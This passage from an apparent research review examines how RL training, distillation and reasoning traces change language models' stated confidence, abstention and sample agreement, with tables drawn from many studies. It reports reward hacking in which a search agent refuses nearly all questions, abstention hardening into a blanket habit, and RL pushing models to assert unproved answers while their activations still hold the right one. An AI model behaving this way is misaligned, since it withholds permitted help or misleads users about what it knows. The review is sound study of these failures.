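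A better test would compare the internal signal before and after training that changes only the reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) comes close to this with small logic puzzles in which a model must say whether a conclusion follows from given rules. Training rewarded an unproved "yes" even when the right answer was "no", and when that reward was high enough, GRPO made the model give an unproved "yes" almost every time. A linear probe fitted before the training could still read the right answer from the activations, so here the reward changed the model's answers without removing the information that they were wrong.

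### Rewards that pay for abstaining

If abstention depends on a threshold set by the reward, rewarding abstention should make a model abstain more often. Zhang and colleagues gave their search agent a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for refusing. The table shows the share of test questions the agent refused and the share it got right. The last column shows accuracy on the questions it answered, for the runs that began with supervised fine-tuning.

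| Reward for refusing | Refused, no supervised stage | Right, no supervised stage | Refused, after supervised stage | Right, after supervised stage | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 0% | – | – | – |
| 0.10 | 99.9% | 0% | – | – | – |
| 0.20 | 92.1% | 0% | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
| 0.40 | – | – | 33.8% | 46.9% | 70.8% |
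| 0.60 | – | – | 42.1% | 43.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.80 | – | – | 44.1% | 42.6% | 74.7% |

Without the supervised stage, a reward of 0.05 for refusing was enough to make the agent refuse 99.9% of the questions. This is strong evidence that abstention depends on the reward, and the refusals can't be a useful sign of low confidence. Refusing so often also wasn't the best way to earn reward. By the formula above, the agent should refuse only when its chance of being right is below 5%. Refusing everything earned about 0.05 per question, while the agent that learned to answer got 49.3% right and would have earned about ten times as much.

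Zhang and colleagues call this collapse reward hacking, and note that refusing is easier than carrying out a search. The arithmetic of GRPO suggests a more specific reason. Suppose a group of eight responses contains one refusal, with a reward of 0.05, and seven wrong answers, with a reward of 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the refusal an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. A refusal with a reward of 0.9 would have the same advantage, and so would a right answer with a reward of 1 in its place. This holds for any group with two distinct reward values, as He and colleagues prove, because the division cancels the size of the difference between them.

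An agent that rarely finds the right answer early in training will produce many groups like this one, and each will push it towards refusing, however small the reward for a refusal. *KARL* (2026) reports the same "abstention trap" with rewards of 1 for right answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers. Once every response in a group is a refusal, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing more from the group, so it doesn't discover that it could have learned to answer. Zhang and colleagues' agent probably avoided the trap because it already got 53% of the test questions right after its supervised stage.

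Even without a collapse, abstention can become a general habit instead of a judgment about each question. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics with a penalty $\lambda$ for wrong answers. The model was right on 70.1% of the training problems when it answered, so answering everything and abstaining on everything give the same average reward at $\lambda = 0.701/0.299$, or about 2.34. When the penalty was well below 2.34, the trained model abstained on 1–3% of problems. When it was four times 2.34, the model abstained on at least 99%, including problems it had always solved before training. At that higher penalty, answering gives more reward than abstaining if the chance of being right is above about 0.9, so a model that judged each problem separately would have kept answering the ones it had always solved.

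He and colleagues trained a model that does vary its threshold. Each training prompt stated a target accuracy $p$, and the penalty was $p/(1-p)$. An earlier attempt with this reward had produced a model that abstained equally often whatever the target. They attributed this to the division by the standard deviation, which they removed, and they scaled the rewards to keep high targets from dominating training. As the target went from 0.1 to 0.9, their version of Qwen3-4B raised its abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight test sets. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

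This is the thought experiment carried out on one set of weights, where changing only the requested threshold changed abstention by 30 points. The model's estimate of being right was poor on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, where it got under 5% right when it had to answer everything. At the targets tested, which averaged 0.45, its accuracy when answering fell short of the target by 0.38 on average. Abstaining more can't bring accuracy up to a target if the model can't tell which few of its answers are right.

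Other methods vary the reward for abstaining from question to question. *TIAR* (2026) notes that rewards of 1, 0 and −1 fix the threshold at 0.5 for every question, and raises the reward for abstaining when most of the model's attempts fail. Zhang and colleagues base the reward on how often an earlier version of the agent got the question right, and reduce it if the agent refuses too much. With their best setting after the supervised stage, the agent refused 19.2% of the test questions and got 52.9% right. The fixed reward of 0.20 led to more refusals and fewer right answers. For unanswerable questions, *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards the model for abstaining and also for identifying the missing information, so a blanket refusal doesn't earn the full reward.

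### Published figures for frontier models

Anthropic reports abstention in the system cards that accompany its models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult factual questions. The model answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was 33.1 points. This is the reward with $\lambda = 1$, so abstaining is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below 0.5.

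Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions when it has no access to sources. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though within the error bars. The additional right and wrong answers must therefore be about equal in number. If the model answers only above a confidence threshold near 0.5, a small drop in that threshold would produce this result even if its knowledge and its estimates had stayed the same. A gain in knowledge combined with greater overconfidence could also produce it, and the overall results can't distinguish the two explanations. In July, Anthropic also reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

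The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" on its AA-Omniscience benchmark. This is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. The newsletter writer karozieminski lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all of which now have successors. These differences are large, but the rate depends on a model's threshold for abstaining as much as on its confidence. A model that never abstains has a rate of 100% whether it gets 5% of the questions right or 95%.

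## Agreement among repeated samples

Anyone who can ask a model the same question several times can measure how often its answers agree, without seeing token probabilities or asking the model to rate its confidence. Unlike the probability of an answer after a single trace, agreement also reflects the uncertainty between traces. But a model can give the same wrong answer consistently, and reinforcement learning may make this more common.

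### What the share of matching answers estimates

Suppose a model answers question $x$ in $k$ independent samples, with final answers $a_1, \dots, a_k$. Sample agreement is the share of the most common answer:

$$s(x) = \max_a \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if sample $j$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. For any fixed answer, the expected share of samples that give it is its marginal probability $P(a \mid x)$. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a model's chance of solving a question as the limit of the share of right answers as the number of samples grows.

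The estimate is rough when there are few samples. Its standard error is $\sqrt{P(1-P)/k}$, which is 0.15 for ten samples and a true probability of 0.6. A model that says "Saturn" 90% of the time will say it ten times out of ten in about 35% of such tests. The share of the leading answer is also too high on average, because the same samples determine which answer leads. If two answers are equally probable, the leader gets 62% of ten samples on average. Estimating the probability of a rare answer takes many more samples. Kim and colleagues drew 256 per question, and when none was right, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of a right answer was below about 1.2%.

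The estimate also holds only for the sampling temperature used. When a model writes a trace first, the temperature acts on every token of the trace, and no simple formula gives the effect on the answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled at 0.5. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used 0.6 and also excluded the least probable tokens. Both settings make answers agree more than a temperature of 1 would, so levels of agreement from different studies aren't directly comparable.

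Measuring agreement also requires a rule for when two answers are the same. If the software compares strings, two wordings of the same answer count as a disagreement. Tan and colleagues treated two responses as equivalent if each implied the other, as judged by a language-inference method. Althoubi compared numbers or option letters after normalizing their format. Even then, one model seemed to give 20 distinct answers on a four-option test until Althoubi excluded responses that matched none of the options.

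Agreement on multiple-choice questions can also come from a preference for a position in the list. According to Althoubi's summary of *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Byerly (2024) found in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems* that repeated sampling amplifies positional errors in long documents.

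### Does an unsure model scatter its answers?

Using agreement as a measure of confidence relies on the assumption that a model that doesn't know the answer will give different answers on different attempts. Majority voting, which means sampling several times and returning the most common answer, relies on the same assumption.

Three hypothetical models each answer one question ten times. The first is right four times and gives six different wrong answers, so agreement is 0.4 and the majority vote is right. The second is also right four times but gives the same wrong answer the other six times, so agreement is 0.6 and the vote is wrong. The third gives that wrong answer all ten times, so agreement is 1.0. The third model does give this answer nearly every time, so the estimate is already accurate and more samples won't help. Agreement measures how consistently a model gives the same answer,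 and whether it matches accuracy depends on how often the model is consistently wrong.

Repeated samples can agree on a wrong answer. Althoubi reports in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA questions on which agreement among its samples was above 0.8. The exact figure is uncertain because students in a graduate course collected the samples in separate runs and didn't record the model versions.

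Tan and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which all the sampled answers are the same and wrong. They drew 15 samples in addition to a model's greedy answer. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise. They tested nine instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. Checking for agreement therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models.

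They then used four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to test how well four kinds of confidence measures distinguish right answers from each type of error. The table gives the range of AUROC across the models and both question sets.

| Measure | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the sampled answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
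| Probability of "True" when asked to judge the answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The first row follows almost directly from the definition of entropy, which here measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings and is zero when they all agree. Tan and colleagues selected errors with complete agreement, so no right answer can have lower entropy. The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't require token probabilities or activations to fail on these errors. The classifier still does fairly well, so the activations contain some sign of the mistake even when the answer never varies.

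A different model is often a better check than more samples from the same one. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a classifier trained on a second model's activations improved the AUROC for self-consistent errors in every case. They didn't compare models before and after any stage of training, and they leave the cause of these errors open.

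### What reinforcement learning does to the spread

If training raises the share of correct samples on a question from 40% to 90%, agreement and accuracy rise together, and calibration need not get worse. Agreement will be too high relative to accuracy if answers also converge on questions that the model still gets wrong. Rewarding correctness could cause this, because it favors giving the same answer to all the questions that the model can't tell apart.

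Kim and colleagues looked at agreement on easy and hard questions separately. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models with RLVR on 7,500 competition mathematics problems and drew 256 responses to each test question before and after training. Of the questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model got right 65 to 128 times before training, 83% rose to at least 129 right responses afterwards. Of those it got right one to four times, 61% stayed in that range and 17% dropped to zero. The entropy of the model's output fell consistently across levels of difficulty. The right answer became dominant on the easier questions but mostly not on the hardest, where lower entropy suggests that the wrong answers had become more alike.

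A group of responses that are all wrong has no effect on a GRPO update, but Kim and colleagues explain that the other questions in the batch still change the shared weights. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, tested this spillover by treating training as a way of collecting samples. Each pass through the training data adds a few answers per question, so they compared all the answers collected up to a given point with an equal number from the untrained model. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on two sets of mathematics problems, and counted mathematically equivalent answers as one.

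GRPO produced fewer distinct answers than plain sampling from the untrained model, including on questions where every answer so far had been wrong. Song and colleagues call this the transfer of diversity degradation. Their comparison is limited evidence about agreement, because the two methods don't leave exactly the same questions unsolved, and because the number of distinct answers can fall without much effect on agreement. For example, if ten answers that each appear once in a thousand samples disappear, the leading answer's share changes by at most one percentage point.

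Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, measured agreement among different models. They trained two small models with GRPO on medical calculations and used a separate model to remove any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning traces. They then gave each trained model's traces to five other models and counted how often those five reached the same answer.

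| Source of the traces | Accuracy of the source model | Accuracy of the five readers | Agreement among the readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before GRPO | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, after GRPO | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before GRPO | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, after GRPO | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

With Llama's traces, the readers' accuracy and agreement rose together. With the distilled model's traces, their agreement more than tripled but their accuracy stayed the same, so the extra agreement was mostly on wrong answers. GRPO had made the traces lead more firmly to one conclusion, whether or not it was right. The experiment doesn't show whether the trained model's own answers vary less from one run to the next.

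### Fewer branches in the reasoning

Agreement on a final answer depends on the steps that lead to it. Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, asked whether RLVR reduces the variety of those steps or only of their wording. They collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 competition problems from four strong reasoning models and merged them into trees. Each node groups steps that another language model judged to have the same mathematical meaning, and the tree branches where solutions take different directions.

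At a branch, Saha and colleagues took two continuations $s^{(1)}$ and $s^{(2)}$ and computed each one's average token log-probability $S$ under the model being tested. They turned these averages into two shares and took the entropy of the shares:

$$P_i = \frac{\exp S(s^{(i)})}{\exp S(s^{(1)}) + \exp S(s^{(2)})}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{2} P_i \ln P_i$$

$H$ is 0.69 if the model has no preference between the two continuations and approaches 0 as it favors one more strongly. Models trained with RLVR had lower values than models distilled from a stronger reasoner in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on the model family. The average drop was small, between 0.006 and 0.035, partly because averaging over tokens shrinks the difference between two texts. In three of the four families, the drop was significantly larger between mathematically different continuations than between two wordings of the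 same step.

In a second test, Saha and colleagues sampled directly from two distilled models, before and after additional RLVR, drawing 128 continuations at each of 200 points. After RLVR, the share of the most common kind of continuation rose by 3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 7 for Gemma-3-12B, and the average number of distinct branches fell by about 2 for Qwen and 8 for Gemma. Since the RLVR models start from the distilled checkpoints, this is good evidence that RLVR itself reduced the variety of reasoning steps.

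Saha and colleagues built their trees only from correct solutions, so their result doesn't show that wrong answers agree more often. It also doesn't show that final answers in general do, because several routes can lead to the same answer. If a model drops all but one of those routes, its sample agreement on that question stays the same.

Less variety can also come with better reasoning. In mazes that a model solves one move at a time, RLVR raised the success rate of a distilled Qwen3-8B from 7.6% to 13.0% and its probability of turning back at a dead end from under 1% to 15%. When the software blocked every move into a wall, however, the distilled model solved 62.6% of mazes and the RLVR model only 39.2%. RLVR had taught the model to avoid illegal moves but made it less likely to try legal alternatives.

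*Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) reports that training with standard GRPO removed most of the entropy per token within the first 20 steps. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), the entropy of the first token and the diversity of the outputs both fell steadily during training.

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's output even more than reinforcement learning does. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) reports that token entropy at reasoning words was 0.97 in a base model and 0.24 after supervised fine-tuning. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), entropy at reflective steps fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after supervised fine-tuning but only to 3.00 after reinforcement learning. Narrow output in a finished model may therefore come from either stage.

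### Reasoning switched on and off in the same model

Althoubi tested a different cause, the reasoning trace, by comparing Qwen3 with and without a trace at 8 and 32 billion parameters. Both modes use the same weights after the same reinforcement learning, so any difference between them comes from writing the trace. The experiment therefore can't show what reinforcement learning did to the model.

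The five benchmarks contain 1,171 problems. Three are competition mathematics (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two are multiple-choice (GPQA-Diamond, with four options, and MMLU-Pro, with ten). Each of the eight models, counting each Qwen3 mode as a model, answered every problem eight times, giving 74,944 samples. Half of the samples belong to the on/off comparison, and the other half come from four Olmo-3 and Gemma-3 models, included to check whether the pattern is specific to Qwen3.

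To measure how concentrated a model's errors are, Althoubi uses a collision index. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a problem, and $n_a$ of them are the particular wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The index is the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the $n$ samples are the same. Suppose five of eight samples are wrong, and their answers are 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20. The index is $(3 \times 2)/(5 \times 4) = 0.3$. It would be 1 if all five were the same and 0 if all five were different. Right answers don't enter the formula, so a model can't raise its index just by being right more often on a given problem.

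The table shows the average index with reasoning on and off. The last two columns show the share of problems on which at most three of eight samples were right, which Althoubi calls the danger zone.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 size | Collision index, on | Collision index, off | Danger zone, on | Danger zone, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.509 | 0.379 | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| | 32B | 0.487 | 0.297 | 3.0% | 11.8% |
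| AIME | 8B | 0.263 | 0.141 | 17.0% | 79.8% |
| | 32B | 0.193 | 0.096 | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.253 | 0.218 | 6.0% | 30.5% |
| | 32B | 0.594 | 0.163 | 4.8% | 31.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.771 | 0.650 | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| | 32B | 0.744 | 0.609 | 27.3% | 38.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.748 | 0.601 | 15.0% | 21.4% |
| | 32B | 0.771 | 0.590 | 11.4% | 18.6% |

The main evidence is that the collision index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, though the error bars include zero in four of them. If the comparisons were independent, all ten would be higher by chance about once in a thousand times, but they aren't fully independent because they come from only two models.

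The two modes get different problems wrong, which could bias the comparison. With reasoning on, the 8B model made at least two errors on only 25 problems in MATH-500, against 117 with reasoning off, and those 25 are probably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems where both modes made at least two errors. The index was again higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, with a median difference of 0.124, down from 0.133 before the restriction.

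The paper also reports that reasoning cut the number of distinct answers on the mathematics sets to between 43% and 65% of the number without it. This is weaker evidence, because a more accurate model makes fewer errors and so gives fewer distinct answers, even if its errors are just as scattered.

Althoubi found that majority voting corrected about the same share of errors with reasoning as without it, although more concentrated errors should make voting less useful. On MATH-500, going from one sample to a vote among eight raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the four without reasoning. The reasoning models already answered 95% to 96% of problems correctly, however, and voting corrected about a quarter of the errors in both groups. Althoubi's explanation is that reasoning concentrates errors on problems where the vote is in doubt but also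 makes such problems rarer. This "danger zone" shrank in all ten comparisons, from 37% of problems to 14% on average.

The explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence for its first half is weak. On danger-zone problems with at least one right sample, the vote selected the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.10$), since there were few such problems for reasoning models.

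### Agreement and token probability under reasoning

Agreement also remained a useful signal of correctness with reasoning on, though a slightly weaker one. On MATH-500, turning reasoning on lowered its AUROC from 0.952 to 0.918 for the 8B model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the 32B model. On the other four benchmarks together, it fell from 0.869 to 0.805 and from 0.893 to 0.830, respectively. The effect didn't go in the same direction on every benchmark, and in the comparison among all eight models the reasoning models did very slightly better.

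Multiple-choice tests also limit the AUROC of any confidence measure, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance $c$ of being right. Its accuracy is $K + (1-K)c$. Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6% on GPQA-Diamond, where $c$ is 0.25, so $K$ is 18% and about half of its right answers were guesses. Even a measure that perfectly separated knowledge from guessing would have an AUROC of only 0.735. The observed 0.605 for agreement is poor, but less so compared with 0.735 than with 1.

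Althoubi also tried giving more weight to samples with higher confidence, as measured by token probabilities, trace length and other signals. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark beat a plain majority vote by a statistically significant margin. The weighted and majority votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time.

Althoubi claims that, for Qwen3-8B, a higher log-probability of the answer predicts correctness with reasoning off and error with reasoning on. Althoubi fitted a linear model on MATH-500 to predict correctness from six signals, including agreement. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on answer log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. For Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes, −0.080 with reasoning off and −0.379 with it on, so Althoubi does not claim a reversal for that model.

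These weights show what log-probability adds once the other five signals are known. With reasoning on, if two answers had the same agreement and other signal values, the one with the higher token probability was less likely to be right. Log-probability on its own could still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The weights come from a single fit per model, without error bars. Althoubi suggests that token probability after a trace reflects how firmly the model settled on an answer during the trace, which fits Yaldiz and colleagues' finding that the answer token copies the trace's conclusion. If so, a high token probability adds little information beyond agreement, and among errors it may mark the ones the model settled on most firmly.

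## Several measures taken on the same models

Most of the results so far come from studies that used a single measure of confidence, each on its own models and questions. When two such studies disagree, the cause could be a difference in the measure, the models or the questions. A few studies apply two or more measures to the same models, which can show which measures change together.

### Distillation, then reinforcement learning

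Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, measured stated confidence and abstention in models built on Qwen2.5, at 14 and 32 billion parameters. At each size they compared the ordinary instruction-tuned model, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen, and a version of R1-Distill-Qwen that other developers trained further with reinforcement learning. This third model is Skywork's OR1-Preview at 32 billion parameters and DeepCoder, which was trained on programming problems, at 14 billion.

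DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen from the base version of Qwen2.5, not the instruction-tuned one, so only the comparison of R1-Distill-Qwen with OR1-Preview or DeepCoder is a direct before-and-after test of reinforcement learning.

The main prompt was an instruction to reason step by step and finish with a best guess and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The table gives accuracy, then ECE, on competition mathematics (AIME), two sets of hard science questions and LiveBench's logic puzzles.

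| Test set | Size | Instruction-tuned | Distilled | Distilled, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 14B | 11.3% / 0.760 | 46.7% / 0.342 | 57.7% / 0.222 |
| | 32B | 9.7% / 0.752 | 65.7% / 0.240 | 51.3% / 0.183 |
| GPQA | 14B | 35.8% / 0.469 | 54.0% / 0.244 | 56.1% / 0.225 |
| | 32B | 39.4% / 0.411 | 62.6% / 0.217 | 63.6% / 0.174 |
| SuperGPQA | 14B | 29.3% / 0.514 | 40.7% / 0.386 | 41.4% / 0.378 |
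| | 32B | 31.2% / 0.446 | 48.1% / 0.352 | 50.4% / 0.298 |
| LiveBench | 14B | 38.0% / 0.540 | 58.7% / 0.265 | 62.7% / 0.222 |
| | 32B | 42.7% / 0.472 | 73.3% / 0.152 | 84.7% / 0.074 |

ECE falls from left to right in all eight rows, with 64% to 94% of the fall occurring during distillation. Reinforcement learning lowers it by a further 0.008 to 0.120. Accuracy also rises during reinforcement learning in seven of the eight rows, which by itself lowers the ECE of an overconfident model. The smallest changes could be due to chance, since GPQA has only 198 questions and the paper gives no error bars.

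Discrimination improved as well. AUROC rose with distillation in every row, and with reinforcement learning in six of the eight. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless suggest that distillation makes a model's errors harder to pick out, because the area under the precision-recall curve for wrong answers often fell. But that metric depends on how many answers are wrong, since a confidence score with no information would get a value equal to the share of wrong answers. For the 32B model on AIME, the metric fell from 0.959 to 0.753 while the share of wrong answers fell much more, from 90% to 34%, so the drop is no reason to think that the errors became harder to detect.

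Zeng and colleagues also write that the models trained with reinforcement learning had the best calibration however they asked for confidence, but their results depend on the prompt. When the model gave its answer and its confidence in one reply, as a percentage or as a probability, ECE was lower after reinforcement learning in all 16 comparisons. When they asked for the confidence in a second turn, ECE was higher after reinforcement learning in five of eight comparisons, including all four test sets at 14B, though by only 0.005 to 0.028. Asking in a second turn also lowered the instruction-tuned 32B model's ECE on AIME from 0.752 to 0.289, about eight times the drop that came with reinforcement learning on the same test.

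### Most of the abstention disappears before reinforcement learning

Two further sets, SimpleQA (introduced above) and FreshQA, contain factual questions. FreshQA asks about facts that can change over time, and some of its questions have a false premise. A language model graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table shows how many of the nearly 5,000 questions each model didn't attempt. The last row shows DeepSeek's own models, V3 and R1, although R1 is not a direct continuation of V3.

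| Models | Instruction-tuned | Distilled | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 480 | – | 81 |

The instruction-tuned 32B model declined about half of the questions, and the distilled one declined fewer than 2%. After reinforcement learning, the first declined only one more question and the second only 13 fewer.

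The distilled models started from the base model, so they may never have had the habit of declining to answer. Zeng and colleagues checked this with two distilled models that started from instruction-tuned models. OpenThinker2-32B left 43 questions unattempted, against 2,492 for its instruction-tuned counterpart, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B left 78, against 1,107. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces can therefore remove the habit, which agrees with the drop that AbstentionBench found in the same Llama model.

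Distillation left so few abstentions that a correctness reward had almost none to remove, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning doesn't reduce abstention. When Shi and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to models that still refused some questions, refusal rates fell sharply.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that small reasoning models may be less able to recognize the limits of their knowledge. Part of the change may instead come from following instructions, because the prompt asked for a "best guess" and didn't offer the option of declining. The AUROC of stated confidence on SimpleQA also stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 at every stage and at both model sizes, which suggests that the models became more willing to answer without becoming much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The comparison is rough, however, because Zeng and colleagues computed these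 figures only on the questions each model attempted, and the instruction-tuned models attempted far fewer.

Reasoning models sometimes abstain more than ordinary ones. Zeng and colleagues cite an OpenAI comparison in which o1, a reasoning model, left more factual questions unattempted than GPT-4o did and was better calibrated.

### Stated confidence on the factual questions

On the factual sets, distillation worsened the calibration of stated confidence. At 32B, ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.623 to 0.702 after distillation, then fell to 0.624 after reinforcement learning. At 14B it rose from 0.625 to 0.719, then fell to 0.705. These figures also cover only attempted questions, so each model is scored on a different set. To correct for this, Zeng and colleagues separated the questions that every model of a given size attempted from those that only the reasoning models attempted. The table again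 gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Questions | Size | Instruction-tuned | Distilled | Distilled, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted by all | 14B | 12.5% / 0.598 | 10.5% / 0.692 | 10.0% / 0.684 |
| | 32B | 17.4% / 0.591 | 17.5% / 0.640 | 17.1% / 0.600 |
| Declined by the instruction-tuned model | 14B | – | 2.4% / 0.718 | 2.8% / 0.690 |
| | 32B | – | 3.7% / 0.717 | 3.2% / 0.653 |

Accuracy on the shared questions is nearly the same for all three 32B models, so the rise and fall in ECE must come almost entirely from changes in stated confidence. Stated confidence rose from the instruction-tuned model to the distilled one, then fell from the distilled model to OR1-Preview. At 14B, reinforcement learning undid only a small part of the increase. Zeng and colleagues call this pattern U-shaped, with calibration at its worst after distillation.

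The instruction-tuned model mostly declined questions that related models got wrong. At 32B, the distilled model got about 90 more right and more than 2,300 more wrong by attempting them. Its stated confidence hardly reflected how often it was wrong. Accuracy plus ECE, the upper limit on average stated confidence, is about 75% on these questions and 82% on the shared ones, although the model was nearly five times as likely to be right on the shared ones.

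On these two sets, ECE fell after reinforcement learning with every prompt, in all 12 comparisons, by 0.004 to 0.014 at 14B and by 0.041 to 0.083 at 32B. Yoon and colleagues tested the same pair of 32B models on TriviaQA and NonambigQA and found ECE slightly higher after reinforcement learning (by 0.010 and 0.024). The two studies used different questions and different ways of stating confidence. The distilled model answered about 73% of TriviaQA questions correctly but only 7% of SimpleQA questions, and a small drop in stated confidence improves calibration much more on a test where nearly every answer is wrong. Together, the two studies suggest that this round of training had only a modest effect on stated confidence for factual questions, and that the direction of the effect depends on the test.

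### Three measures with and without a trace

*The Cost of Reasoning* compares token probability with sample agreement in four instruction-tuned vision-language models: Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B and Qwen3-VL at 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model answered every question twice, once directly and once after a prompt to reason step by step. The weights stayed the same, so any difference comes from the reasoning trace. The four test sets cover general knowledge about pictures (OK-VQA), mathematics with figures (MathVista), expert-level questions presented as images (MMMU-Pro-Vision) and naming the breed of a pet (Oxford-IIIT Pet). The pet set is a control, since reasoning should help little there.

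The researchers calculated three measures:

- the probability of the answer's tokens, multiplied together
- the normalized probability of "yes" when the model judges its own answer, which they call self-reported confidence although the model doesn't state a figure
- agreement among ten samples

Without a reasoning trace, answer probability had the lowest ECE in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and test set. With a trace, agreement among samples had the lowest ECE in 13 and tied with answer probability in one more. The trace raised the ECE of answer probability in 13 combinations and lowered that of agreement in all 16. It lowered the ECE of the probability of "yes" in 10 and raised it in 6.

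Higher accuracy can't fully explain why agreement became better calibrated. On OK-VQA, reasoning made all four models less accurate, yet the ECE of agreement still fell for each of them. Their samples must have agreed less often after reasoning, which brought agreement closer to accuracy. Part of this may come from a sampling penalty for reusing tokens, which acts mainly on long outputs and was applied to three of the four models. InternVL3 ran without the penalty and shows the same pattern, so the penalty isn't the whole cause.

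The researchers also compared Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason, mainly using the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how well a confidence score orders the answers. To compute it, one discards the least confident answers first and records how fast the error rate falls. PRR is 1 if the error rate falls as fast as it would under a perfect ordering, 0 if the score does no better than random discarding, and negative if it does worse. The table gives PRR, where higher is better, and then ECE, where lower is better.

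| Test set | Measure | Instruct, answer only | Instruct, prompted to reason | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | Answer probability | 0.710 / 0.061 | 0.231 / 0.170 | 0.120 / 0.228 |
| | Probability of "yes" | 0.709 / 0.198 | 0.314 / 0.260 | 0.538 / 0.208 |
| | Agreement | 0.525 / 0.143 | 0.264 / 0.103 | 0.223 / 0.117 |
| OK-VQA | Answer probability | 0.525 / 0.199 | 0.241 / 0.270 | 0.110 / 0.341 |
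| | Probability of "yes" | 0.465 / 0.330 | 0.441 / 0.382 | 0.190 / 0.339 |
| | Agreement | 0.436 / 0.227 | 0.478 / 0.217 | 0.502 / 0.180 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | Answer probability | 0.450 / 0.485 | 0.123 / 0.525 | 0.357 / 0.433 |
| | Probability of "yes" | 0.380 / 0.528 | 0.409 / 0.384 | 0.112 / 0.425 |
| | Agreement | 0.107 / 0.528 | 0.434 / 0.336 | 0.455 / 0.284 |
| MathVista | Answer probability | 0.432 / 0.214 | 0.219 / 0.224 | 0.011 / 0.189 |
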